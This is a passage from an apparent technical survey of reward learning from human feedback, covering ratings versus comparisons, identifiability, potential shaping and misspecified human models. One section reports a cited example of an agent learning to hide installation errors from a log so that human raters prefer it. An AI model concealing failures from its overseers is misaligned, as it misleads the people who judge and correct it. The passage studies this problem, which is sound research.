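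These experiments undermine the idea that comparisons are inherently the best training data, but they cannot test the main reason for using comparisons, which is that real people are less consistent when they give ratings. The simulated raters of Metz and colleagues make random errors of a size the researchers chose, and their standards do not drift during a session. Metz and colleagues call for human studies to find realistic error sizes.

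Such studies are scarce. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review that found researchers had tested fewer than half of the preference-based algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 on people other than themselves. White and colleagues did ask people to try both ratings and comparisons. Participants found ratings less demanding, discouraging and frustrating, and ratings could also produce better agents.

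In the human study of R4, eight participants rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both. They could choose their own scales and used between 4 and 12 classes. Some put only one clip in a class, and people often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. Even so, agents trained with R4 on the hopping task earned an average return of 1,410, against 724 for agents trained on the same data with the earlier rating loss. Participants rated their workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. The study shows that people can give useful ratings, but not that ratings are better than comparisons, because no participant made comparisons.

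Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), however, report in *The Benefits of Diversity* that most published studies favour comparisons over ratings, and that they know of only one exception. One difficulty with ratings is that the best items all get top marks, so they can't be told apart. The same problem arises late in an agent's training if nearly every trip is rated "good".

The way people make comparisons also matters. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), expert users either compared two clips at a time or explored and compared whole groups of them. Agents trained on the group comparisons earned an average reward of 1,043, versus 648 for those trained on pairs. But users found the pairwise method easier. All but one gave more preferences with the group method, so part of its advantage may come from having more data.

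### Using both

Nothing forces a designer to choose. The model of Fageot and colleagues, called SCoRa, handles ratings and comparisons together by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item. In the simplest case, where the only ratings are "good" and "bad",

P("good") = 1 / [1 + exp(−(*G* − θ₀))]

The threshold θ₀ is the return at which a trip is neither good nor bad, and the program learns it along with the rewards. If θ₀ is −6 and *w* is 2, the owner calls the detour "good" with probability 0.73 and the crossing with probability 0.27. This model treats a "bad" press much as Jeon and colleagues do, but it compares the trip with a fixed standard instead of the route the owner expected.

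In simulations with a fixed budget, Fageot and colleagues found that combining ratings and comparisons worked better than using either alone, provided that the main goal was to order the best items correctly and the program directed its comparisons to those items. Quick ratings can then sort most of the items, and the more laborious comparisons can separate the best ones.

Mixing kinds of feedback does not always help. When Metz and colleagues averaged the reward models from all six kinds, the result matched the best single kind on one running task but did no better than average on a walking task. In their preliminary tests, smaller combinations often did better than the full set, especially when they left out the weakest kind.

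SCoRa's single threshold may also be too simple to model a person who trains an agent over a long session. In MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dog experiment, people scored the same move differently depending on how the dog had behaved before, which no fixed value of θ₀ can explain.

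## How much of the reward the feedback can determine

Even if the human model is right and the owner will answer any number of questions, Premise 3 still requires the answers to contain enough information to settle the choices the robot will face. They may not, because different reward functions can produce the same answers. An owner who never makes a mistake and always picks the detour over the crossing must have a *w* above 1, but it could be 2 or 200, and asking the same question again will not narrow it down.

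Skalse and colleagues generalized this observation by treating a source of feedback as a function *f* from reward functions to data. If the feedback is noisy, the data are the exact probabilities of each answer, which unlimited feedback would reveal. Two reward functions belong to the same group when *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂). A program that fits the data perfectly may learn any member of the true reward's group, so the reward is only partially identifiable.

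Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and colleagues describe the use as another function, *g*, such as the one that takes a reward function and returns the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂) always implies *g*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂), because every reward function in a group then serves the purpose equally well. Error-free choices between the crossing and the detour sort the values of *w* into three groups: below 1, exactly 1 and above 1. In the original room, the robot only needs to know which group *w* is in. If the detour takes 9 steps, however, the crossing is better when *w* is 2 and the detour is better when *w* is 4. Both values are in the group above 1, so the robot may choose wrongly.

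### Potential shaping

The most important harmless change to a reward function comes from work on reward shaping, which means adding rewards for progress. Shaping went wrong in the boat race, and Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls a similar failure. An agent that was supposed to ride a bicycle to a goal earned extra reward for moving towards the goal and lost nothing for moving away, so it rode in circles.

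Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that never has this effect. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and changes the reward to

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

A two-step path goes from a door through a hall to a table, with rewards of 0 and then 1 and no discounting. If the hall has a potential of 10 and the door and table each have a potential of 0, the first reward becomes 0 + 10 − 0 = 10 and the second becomes 1 + 0 − 10 = −9. The total is still 1, because the hall's potential is added once and subtracted once.

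The same cancellation happens on longer paths. With discounting, the return of every trajectory from the same start changes by −Φ(start), so the best one remains the best. Loops gain nothing either. In the corridor where a trainer gave +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back, going back and forth earned 0.5 each time, so no potential could have produced those rewards. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, a step back earns −1 and the loop earns nothing.

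Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a bad policy optimal in some environment, so a designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot safely make one.

Comparisons of whole paths therefore cannot distinguish rewards of 0 and 1 from rewards of 10 and −9, but comparisons of fragments can. An owner who compares the two steps as separate clips picks the second with probability 0.73 if the rewards are 0 and 1, and almost never if they are 10 and −9.

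### What each kind of feedback determines

Skalse and colleagues worked out what several kinds of feedback cannot determine about the reward, given unlimited data, a correct model of the human, and an environment with finitely many states and actions. The last column applies to an agent that will operate in the same environment.

| Feedback | What it leaves open | Enough to find the best policy? |
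|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Rewards for steps that cannot happen | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Potential shaping, if all starting states have the same potential; rewards for steps the agent can never reach | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least the scale of the rewards; in some environments, everything except their order and which of them are zero | Not always |
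| Error-free comparisons of full trajectories | At least the scale, and everything that noisy comparisons of full trajectories leave open | Not always |
| Demonstrations with Boltzmann noise | Any potential shaping; how an action's reward varies with its outcome | Yes |
| Perfect demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |

Skalse and colleagues' result for noisy fragments relies on letting the person compare a single step with an empty clip, whose return is 0. If the person picks the step with probability *P*, its reward is log(*P*/(1 − *P*))/β. In practice the owner would have to answer the unusual question of whether a step is better than nothing at all.

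If both clips in every pair have the same length, as is common, the comparisons cannot show whether a constant has been added to the reward at every step. Adding 2 to each step turns the delivery robot's −1 on bare floor into +1, so wandering forever earns more than delivering the parcel. The constant is harmless in tasks that never end or always take the same number of steps. The 2017 system of Christiano and colleagues mostly avoided this problem because it did not let episodes end early. Skalse and colleagues leave open how limits on clip length affect the result in general.

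In a demonstration with Boltzmann noise, the person takes better actions exponentially more often. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such demonstrations determine how the true reward ranks all policies in that environment. Perfect demonstrations determine only which policies are best, except in trivial environments. Suppose the room also has a slow route of 9 steps on bare floor. The owner always demonstrates the 5-step detour, which fits both *w* = 2 and *w* = 4. The crossing is better than the slow route if *w* = 2 but worse if *w* = 4. If the robot never discovers the detour, it has to choose between the crossing and the slow route, and the demonstrations do not show which is better.

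Even the result for perfect demonstrations requires the person to take every optimal action some of the time. Otherwise an action the person never takes might be as good as the ones they do take, and a reward of zero everywhere would fit the data.

Economists worked out part of this theory first. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002), and later work by Cao and colleagues, with the result that expert behaviour determines a reward only up to a potential. This version of the result assumes that the reward depends on the state and action but not the outcome.

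The same method applies to a trainer who presses "good" or "bad". If the presses measure the reward for each step, they determine it directly. If they measure the long-term value of each action, they determine the average reward for every action but not how it varies with the outcome. If they measure exact advantages, they also can't distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping, because shaping lowers the value of a state and of every action in it by the same Φ(*s*). A perfect trainer for COACH would therefore give the same feedback whether the rewards were 0 and 1 or 10 and −9. Labels of "right" and "wrong" for every action are exactly as informative as perfect demonstrations.

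### Order and size

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because error-free answers give only the order of the options. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 2 and 3 to one owner and 0, 2 and 10 to another. Both owners rank the outcomes the same way, so they would give the same error-free answers. But a coin flip between the worst and best outcomes is worth 1.5 to the first owner and 5 to the second, so only the second should choose it over the middle outcome. When a robot's actions have uncertain results, the order alone is therefore not enough to choose the right action for each owner.

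Under the Boltzmann model, mistakes supply this information because they become rarer as the difference between the options grows. The first owner picks the best outcome over the middle one with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.9997. In the rug room, an owner who picks the detour with probability *P* has

*w* = 1 + ½ log(*P*/(1 − *P*))

A rate of 98.2 per cent, for example, gives a *w* of 3. Two reward functions that agree on every such probability also agree on every difference in return.

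An owner who never makes mistakes can still reveal sizes by comparing gambles instead of single outcomes, or by comparing enough different paths. Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences between all lotteries over trajectories leave only the scale, potential shaping with equal potential at the starting states, and the rewards of unreachable steps undetermined. With paths, if the owner prefers a 10-step detour to crossing the rug, but prefers crossing to a 12-step detour, then *w* lies between 3.5 and 4.5. Error-free comparisons therefore fail to reveal sizes mainly in environments that offer too few alternatives.

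Comparisons and demonstrations also differ in how quickly and how far they narrow down the reward. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured how many reward functions remained possible in a small grid world. After five pieces of feedback, demonstrations had ruled out the most, because each one shows that a path is at least as good as every alternative from the same start. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out more than demonstrations, because they also rank the inferior paths against each other.

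Larian and colleagues prove that this reversal holds generally under their assumptions, but the proof treats a demonstration as a list of comparisons between paths. This suits the grid worlds in their experiments, where each action always has the same result. When results depend on chance, a demonstration can reveal something that error-free comparisons of outcomes do not. For example, someone who demonstrates taking the coin flip instead of the middle outcome must value the best outcome at more than 4.

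### Moving to a new environment

An owner may train the robot in one house and use it in another. Potential shaping remains harmless if only the effects of actions change, but another ambiguity can become serious. Suppose that squeezing past a vase breaks it one time in ten. The owner who steers the robot by remote control chooses the action, not the outcome, so the demonstrations depend only on the average reward of squeezing past. Here are three reward functions with the same average:

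| Reward if the vase survives | Reward if it breaks | Average if 10% break | Average if 50% break |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −41 | −5 | −21 |
| −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| −31.25 | +231.25 | −5 | +100 |

In the first house, the robot behaves the same way under all three reward functions. In a house with a narrower gap, where half the attempts break the vase, the first makes the robot avoid the gap and the third makes it seek out the gap.

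Skalse and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind. Whatever average reward is chosen for each action whose effects differ between the two environments, some reward function matches those averages in the new environment and still fits the original demonstrations perfectly. In the proof, the old and new averages give two equations whose unknowns are the rewards for the possible outcomes. These equations always have a solution when the two sets of probabilities differ.

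Skalse and Abate show that the guarantee fails however small the difference is, even if it affects only one state. But when the difference is small, the failure requires extreme rewards. If the chance of breaking the vase rises only from 10 to 11 per cent, an average of +100 in the new house requires about −1,055 for an intact vase and +9,445 for a broken one. A learning program designed to produce small or simple rewards would be unlikely to arrive at these numbers. The theorem covers the worst case, but Skalse and Abate outline a probabilistic version of their analysis that could take such likelihoods into account.

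The theorem applies to demonstrations and any other feedback that depends only on the values of actions, including presses that measure long-term value or advantage, but not to comparisons of what actually happened. An owner who compares a clip with a broken vase to one without can show how much the breakage matters, and a robot can use that information in a house where vases break more often. But comparisons from the first house provide no information about steps that were impossible there. If only the second house has a staircase, the robot's reward for going downstairs depends on how its reward model happens to generalise.

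The theorem also requires a reward that can depend on the next state. A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot be redistributed between the intact and the broken vase. A designer can often make such a reward reflect the outcome by recording the broken vase as part of the state and penalizing it one step later. But Skalse and colleagues caution that the program may have no data on the extra states, and that assuming the outcome does not matter may be wrong. Some ambiguity also remains when the reward depends only on the current state and action, because potential shaping then uses the average potential of the next state, which changes with the effects of the actions.

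A change in the discount rate causes a similar problem. Suppose one path has rewards of 0 and then 1, and another has 0 and then 2. The second is better at any discount rate above 0. Potential shaping at γ = 1 can turn the first path's rewards into 10 and −9 without changing its total. If the robot then uses γ = 0.5, the first path is worth 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 and the second only 1, so the robot takes the worse path. Skalse and Abate prove that demonstrations cannot guarantee the right policy after any change in the discount rate, as long as the agent's actions affect what happens next.

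### Learning across several environments

Most kinds of feedback from one environment leave similar aspects of the reward undetermined, so combining them may not help much. Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting feedback in several environments instead. Cao and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that this makes demonstrations less ambiguous.

Larian and colleagues prove a version that covers comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and uses of an off switch. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as steps taken and steps on a rug, with the same features and weights in every environment. Each piece of feedback then shows that one path's weighted sum is at least as high as another's.

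Suppose every route through the first house crosses the same doormat once. The penalty for crossing it, *m*, lowers every route's return equally and cancels out of every comparison of full routes, so unlimited feedback of this kind cannot reveal it. In a second house, one route takes 5 steps and crosses a mat, while another takes 8 steps and avoids it. A single error-free choice between these routes shows whether *m* is above or below 3.

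The proof generalises this example. If the second environment allows the owner to compare features in a combination that the first does not, then some change to the weights affects no comparison in the first but, if large enough, reverses a preference in the second. The theorem guarantees no benefit from a second house that offers the same trade-offs as the first. Shorter clips would also reveal the penalty for the doormat, since some would include the mat and others would not, but they cannot reveal the penalty for something the first house lacks.

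The choice of environment can matter even when two environments contain the same features. Larian and colleagues compared two grid worlds with the same two kinds of cell in different layouts. Feedback from one layout was enough to find a reward that worked in both, but feedback from the other was not.

They also designed an algorithm that picks the environments offering the most new information, then the most useful feedback within them. They tested it on two families of 50 simulated environments, holding out 10 from each for testing. Agents trained on the learned reward performed perfectly in the unseen environments of one family and nearly perfectly in those of the other. They did clearly worse when the feedback was chosen at random with the same budget. The algorithm needed about 4 to 12 environments on average, depending on the type of feedback and the family.

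The teacher in these experiments was a program that had access to the true reward and never made a mistake. The results show that a few well-chosen environments can be enough, but an ordinary owner would not know which ones to choose.

### What unlimited feedback assumes

Real feedback is finite, and the formula for *w* becomes hard to use when mistakes are rare. An owner with a *w* of 3 mistakenly picks the crossing in about 2 per cent of choices, and one with a *w* of 4 in about 0.25 per cent. In 100 choices, the first owner would make about two mistakes and the second probably none. But the first also has about a one in six chance of making none, so the robot could not tell from a perfect record which owner it has. In a room where the right route depends on whether *w* is above 3.5, the robot would need far more answers, or a question whose options are closer in value.

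The theorems of Skalse and colleagues also assume that the owner follows the human model exactly. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows how much the information in mistakes depends on this. In its model, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference in reward multiplied by the person's attention, plus a default tendency to pick one of the options. An owner who picks the detour 88 per cent of the time has log-odds of 2, which could arise in several ways:

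| Attention | Default towards the detour | Difference in return | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If attention and defaults can vary from pair to pair, every reward function can fit any set of choice probabilities, so neither more answers of the same kind nor a larger reward model can show which one is correct. A program can use prior beliefs about the reward, but it cannot use the choices to correct those beliefs if they are wrong.

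Smaller departures from the usual model leave less of the reward undetermined. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets each response from a language model have its own average reward and spread, so that people agree about some responses more than others. Comparisons then cannot determine the zero point or the scale, but neither affects which response has the highest average. The paper's method determines both by also using judgments of whether each response passes two set standards. If the standards are 0 and 1, and a response passes them 84 and 50 per cent of the time, its average reward and spread are both 1.

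Even when the human model is correct, how much a program can learn depends on which model it is. According to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), preferences identify the reward better if people judge how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour than if they add up the rewards they see. Many behavioural scientists think that people discount the future hyperbolically, so that a short delay matters much more when a reward is close than when it is far away. Skalse and Abate, in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that demonstrations from such a person are generally not enough to identify the right optimal policy.

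## What goes wrong when the model of the human is wrong

Premise 4 requires the human model to be close enough to how people really respond, and one wrong number in the model can change what the robot does. Suppose *w* is 2, the owner's rationality β is 0.5, and the program is given the true penalty of 1 per step. The detour's return is 2 higher than the crossing's, so the owner picks the detour with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.5 × 2)), or 73 per cent. If the program assumes β = 1, it infers from this rate that the returns differ by only 1. Since the difference is 2*w* − 2, it estimates *w* as 1.5.

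In the original room the mistake does no harm, because 1.5 is still above 1. Suppose that in another room the short route crosses four squares of rug and the detour takes seven extra steps. Crossing lowers the owner's reward by 4 × 2 = 8 and the detour lowers it by 7, so the robot should take the detour. Under the learned reward, crossing subtracts only 4 × 1.5 = 6, so the robot crosses. More answers from the same owner would only increase the program's confidence in the wrong value of 1.5.

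### How much error a program can tolerate

The harm in this example comes from fixing the step penalty in advance. If the program had learned that penalty too, from clips varied enough to determine it, it would have estimated 0.5 for a step and 1 for a square of rug, half the true values. The total penalty would then be 4 for crossing the second room and 3.5 for the detour, so the robot would take the detour. A wrong β on its own rescales the whole reward function, which does not change which behaviour is best.

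*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out which errors in the human model are harmless. An error counts as harmless if the learned reward still has the same best policies as the true reward or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order. The paper proves its results for learning from demonstrations, where a program watches how a person acts, and assumes the program has unlimited data.

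| What the program assumes | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows the Boltzmann model | Any, as long as the best actions are the likeliest ones in every state | A wrong β |
| The person always acts optimally | None | None |

The first entry allows large errors in the model's predictions. If an owner takes the detour 60 per cent of the time when the model predicts 88 per cent, the robot still learns to take it. But an owner who crosses the rug on 55 per cent of trips out of habit would teach the robot to cross. The stricter standard allows a wrong β only if the owner's real β is the same in every state, so it isn't met when the owner is careful near the vase and careless elsewhere.

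Not all of this carries over to comparisons, because knowing how a person ranks the outcomes is not enough to guide a robot whose actions have uncertain results. In a demonstration, the person chooses between actions, so the choice already takes into account how likely each outcome is.

Under either model, the guarantee fails if the program is wrong about the environment. Suppose squeezing past a vase has a reward of −1 if the vase survives and −41 if it breaks. Half the attempts break it, so the owner's demonstrations show that squeezing past has an average reward of −21. A program that knows the reward for a safe passage but assumes only one attempt in ten breaks the vase will infer a reward of −201 for a breakage. The guarantee also fails if the program assumes the wrong discount rate for the person.

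In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small mistake about the environment or the discount rate can produce a reward function very different from the true one, although in 2023 they had presumed the effect would be small. The same is true of small errors in the observed behaviour. An owner picks the detour 50.25 per cent of the time if it is better by 0.01 and 49.75 per cent of the time if it is worse by 0.01, so a tiny error in the measured rate can reverse the sign of the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate point out that their proof about behaviour relies on reward functions very close to zero, which may be rare. The result should therefore worry a designer less when the owner feels strongly about the rug.

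### Judging decisions instead of adding up rewards

Besides having the wrong β, a program may be wrong to assume that people judge each clip by adding up its rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue against this assumption in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In their example, every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. The agent takes two steps towards the goal in one clip and two steps away from it in the other. Both clips have a return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose between them at random, though most people would surely pick the first.

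In another example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash. The other clip shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because the scrape lowers the second clip's total and the crash has not happened yet.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. If every action has a certain result and there is no discounting,

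regret(clip) = *V*\*(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + *V*\*(end)]

where *V*\* is the value of a state under the best policy. Suppose both clips start five steps from the goal, where *V*\* is −5. Two steps towards the goal cost 2 and leave the agent at a value of −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps away cost 2 and leave it at −7, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The model then uses the logistic function as before, with regret in place of return:

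P(*A* ≻ *B*) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(regret(*B*) − regret(*A*)))]

The person picks the clip that makes progress with probability 0.98.

When results depend on chance, the regret of a clip is the sum of *V*\*(*s*) − *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) over its steps, where *Q*\* is the action value under the best policy. Each term is the negative of the action's advantage. COACH interprets a press as the advantage over the agent's current policy, whereas regret compares the agent with the best policy. Luck doesn't affect regret, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins.

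The regret model and the usual model make identical predictions when two complete trips have the same start and involve no chance, so an owner's choice between crossing the rug and going round it gives the same estimate of *w* under both. The two models differ for short clips that stop partway through a task, the kind Christiano and colleagues showed to their contractors.

### What regret reveals about the reward

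Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited preferences based on regret, covering every pair of clips of a given length, are enough to find a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Regret is never negative, and it is zero only when every action in the clip is a best action, so the clips that never lose a comparison show which actions are best in each state. Any reward function that fits all the preferences must rank the same clips highest, and therefore has the same best policies. This holds even if people never make mistakes and the program does not know their discount rate.

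Preferences based on total reward do not always have this property. Suppose an agent can finish a task in one step worth −10 or in two steps worth −4 each, and people compare single steps without error. They prefer either −4 step to the −10 step. They would have the same preferences if the two steps were worth −6 each, but then the one-step route would be better. Comparisons of clips of equal length also cannot reveal a constant added to every step (see the section on identifiability), and comparisons of one-step clips contain no information about the discount rate.

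The theorem shows that people's preferences would be more informative if they were based on regret. For that, people must recognise the best action when they see it, which is harder in an unfamiliar task. The guarantee also holds only in the environment where people gave the preferences. Regret depends only on the values of actions, so when the robot moves to a new house, it leaves the same ambiguities as other feedback that depends only on those values.

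### The study with human labels

To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to judge clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The reward was 50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and −1 or −2 for each move, depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The researchers taught participants these rewards as sums of money and let them drive the van, then asked each of them to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

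| Human model | Average loss on preferences held out from fitting |
|---|---|
| Choice at random | 0.69 |
| Total reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model predicted people's choices better than the total reward model did. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more. But neither model predicted the choices well. The regret model's loss of 0.57 means it gave people's actual answers a probability of about 57 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the total reward model and 50 per cent for guessing.

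Knox and colleagues also trained reward functions on the preferences. With about 180 or more preferences, both models led to nearly optimal driving. With about 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. The better human model's main advantage was therefore that it needed less data, at least in this task. The researchers had even collected some of the clips specifically to help the total-reward model. Without those clips, it did worse than driving at random.

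The study provides only limited evidence about what people want, because it gave participants the reward function in the instructions and tested how they applied it. Someone judging a robot in their own home has no such instructions and may not know the best route.

Regret is also harder to compute than total reward, which requires only the rewards in the clip. Regret requires the best policy's values, which change whenever the program revises its estimate of the reward. Knox and colleagues approximated these values by working out in advance how a set of policies would behave, then using the best of those policies for each new estimate. This method is practical on a small grid but difficult for a language model.

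### Mistaking advantage for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why systems built on the total-reward model can work even if people judge by regret. The program looks for a function whose sum over each clip explains the choices. If people judge by regret, that function is the advantage under the best policy, and the program then uses it as a reward.

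Using the optimal advantage function as a reward does no harm if the fit is perfect. In every state the best action has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so an agent that maximises the sum of these rewards always takes the best action. The result is the same as potential shaping with *V*\* as the potential. It also makes learning easier, because the reward at each step immediately shows whether the action was right.

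An imperfect fit can bring back the loops that Knox and Stone found with human praise. In a corridor where each step has a reward of −1, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step back has an advantage of −2. If the program added 1.5 to both advantages, they would fit comparisons of equal-length clips just as well. The agent would then get 1.5 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back, so it could go back and forth forever, gaining 1 per round trip. If the program subtracted 1.5 instead, the agent would have a reason to end the task as soon as possible, even in a task where it should keep going.

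Knox and colleagues compared two ways of using the learned function in 1,080 simulated runs. One agent treated it as a reward and planned ahead, while the other took the action with the highest value in each state. Their performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which agent would do better by checking whether the most rewarding loop had a positive total reward and whether the task was supposed to end. Adding clips that continued after the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for each further step, only partly fixed the problem.

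The paper also applies this explanation to chatbots. In the usual training method, the reward model scores one reply at a time, and training ignores later turns of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because an early reply can affect everything that follows. An advantage already includes those effects, so if the score is an advantage, choosing the reply with the highest score is correct. The training code is the same under either interpretation. However, the experiments used simulated preferences in small grid worlds, so they do not show that people who rate chatbots judge by regret.

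Another option is to change how people answer so that their answers fit the model. Knox and colleagues called for research on this, and Hatgis-Kessell and others later tested three methods: showing people the quantities they should compare under a given model, training them to follow a particular model, and rewording the question. All three had significant effects. The first requires someone to know the true reward already, so it is mainly useful in experiments. Training and rewording could help in practice, although people would still have to estimate the regret or total reward for themselves.

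### Options the person never considered

The Boltzmann model also needs a list of the options the person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

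The same thing can happen in the rug room. Suppose *w* is 4, but the owner thinks a sofa is blocking the detour and steers the robot across the rug. If the program assumes the detour was available, this one demonstration multiplies the odds of *w* = 0 against *w* = 4 by more than 350. But the demonstration is not evidence about *w*, because the owner saw no alternative.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grid worlds containing lava, with 24 runs for each type of error. They measured how much return a robot lost by using the wrong list of options instead of the right one.

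| Options the robot assumed | Whether the person could choose the best option | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the person's options and some others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's options and some others | No | 0.228 |
| Some of the person's options and some others | No | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero for every type of error. The large average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. These happened when the person had only bad options and picked the least bad, while the robot's list contained that choice and nothing worse. In one case, the person chose a path that crossed slightly less lava than their other options, but every other path on the robot's list was shorter and crossed less lava. The robot inferred that the person liked both lava and long walks, when the person disliked both.

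A wrong list can also help by chance. If the person would make the same choice from either of two lists, and each is equally likely to be the real one, the expected loss from confusing them is zero. Freedman and colleagues suggest making the robot's list too long rather than too short, so it is more likely to include something worse than the person's choice. This reduces the risk of disaster but does not solve the peanut problem, where the list was already too long. Their experiments used mostly random lists, so they show how bad the errors can be but not how often real people cause them.

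### Events the labeller does not see

Even when the program knows which options a person is comparing, the clips may not show the person everything that happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives the example of an agent that installs software while a person reads only the log. The agent can hide error messages, so a log with no errors may mean that the installation succeeded or that the agent concealed a failure. The paper models the person's belief as a probability for each sequence of events that could have produced the log.

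Suppose a successful installation is worth 5 to the person, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6 because it takes longer to fix. If the person thinks an empty log hides a failure with probability *p*, the empty log has an average value of 5(1 − *p*) − 6*p* = 5 − 11*p*. This is better than the −5 for a visible error unless *p* is above 91 per cent. Even a person who thinks the agent is probably hiding something will therefore tend to prefer the empty log, and the agent will learn to hide its errors.

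The person's suspicion can also make an honest agent wasteful. Suppose the agent could print a long report proving that the installation succeeded, and reading it would take time the person values at 1. If *p* is 0.3, the empty log seems worth 1.7 and the report is worth 4, so the person picks the report. The agent learns to write one every time, although the person would be better off with a successful installation and no report.

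A program could try to correct for this by including the person's beliefs in the human model, but it would have to know what they are. *When Your AIs Deceive You* points out that the person's suspicion may depend on the circumstances, since an entirely empty log may seem more or less suspicious than one that is empty only after a successful step. Even knowing *p* might not be enough. If *p* is 0.5, the empty log is worth −0.5 on average, which fits values of 5 for success and −6 for a hidden failure, but also values of 0 and −1. Choices between logs cannot distinguish these pairs of values unless some other log separates success from hidden failure.

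### Several labellers treated as one

So far one owner has given all the feedback, but companies that train language models pool answers from many people. If the labellers differ in how carefully they answer, the pooled answers may not fit any single β. Suppose half of them follow the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and the other half press keys at random. They compare each kind of damage with no damage. When the damage costs 4, the careful half avoid it 98 per cent of the time and the random half 50 per cent, so the pooled rate is 74 per cent. A program that assumes β = 1 for everyone infers a cost of 1.05. When the damage costs 1.5, the pooled rate is 66 per cent and the inferred cost is 0.66.

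The program has therefore shrunk the larger penalty much more than the smaller one. A robot choosing between causing the larger damage once and the smaller damage twice should choose the smaller damage, because the total penalty is 3 instead of 4. Under the learned reward, the smaller damage twice has a penalty of 1.32 and the larger damage once has a penalty of only 1.05, so the robot makes the wrong choice, and rescaling the whole reward cannot correct it.

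A program that knows how reliable each person is can use this to choose whom to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that a less rational teacher can be the better choice. If the program is trying to learn whether the detour is better by 2 or by 3, a teacher with β = 4 is little help, because they pick the detour more than 99.9 per cent of the time either way. A teacher with β = 0.5 picks it 73 per cent of the time if the difference is 2 and 82 per cent if it is 3, so how often this teacher makes a mistake helps to show which is true.

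Barnett and colleagues tested the idea with 21 simulated teachers who compared restaurants. For each question, their program chose the teacher whose answer was expected to most improve its estimate of the reward. After 100 questions, it had learned the reward more accurately than programs that always chose the most rational teacher or picked one at random. It tended to choose rational teachers first, to learn which features were good or bad, and less rational ones later, to learn how much each feature mattered. But the program was given every teacher's β in advance, and all the teachers had the same reward function.

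The problem is harder when labellers want different things. Suppose 60 per cent of labellers rank three answers *A*, *B*, *C* from best to worst, and the other 40 per cent rank them *B*, *C*, *A*. Most labellers prefer *A* to *B*, but if every pair appears equally often, a single reward function fitted to all the comparisons puts *B* first. This is because *B* wins 70 per cent of its comparisons overall (40 per cent against *A* and 100 per cent against *C*), while *A* wins 60 per cent against each rival. If labellers had compared only *A* and *B*, the reward function would have put *A* first.

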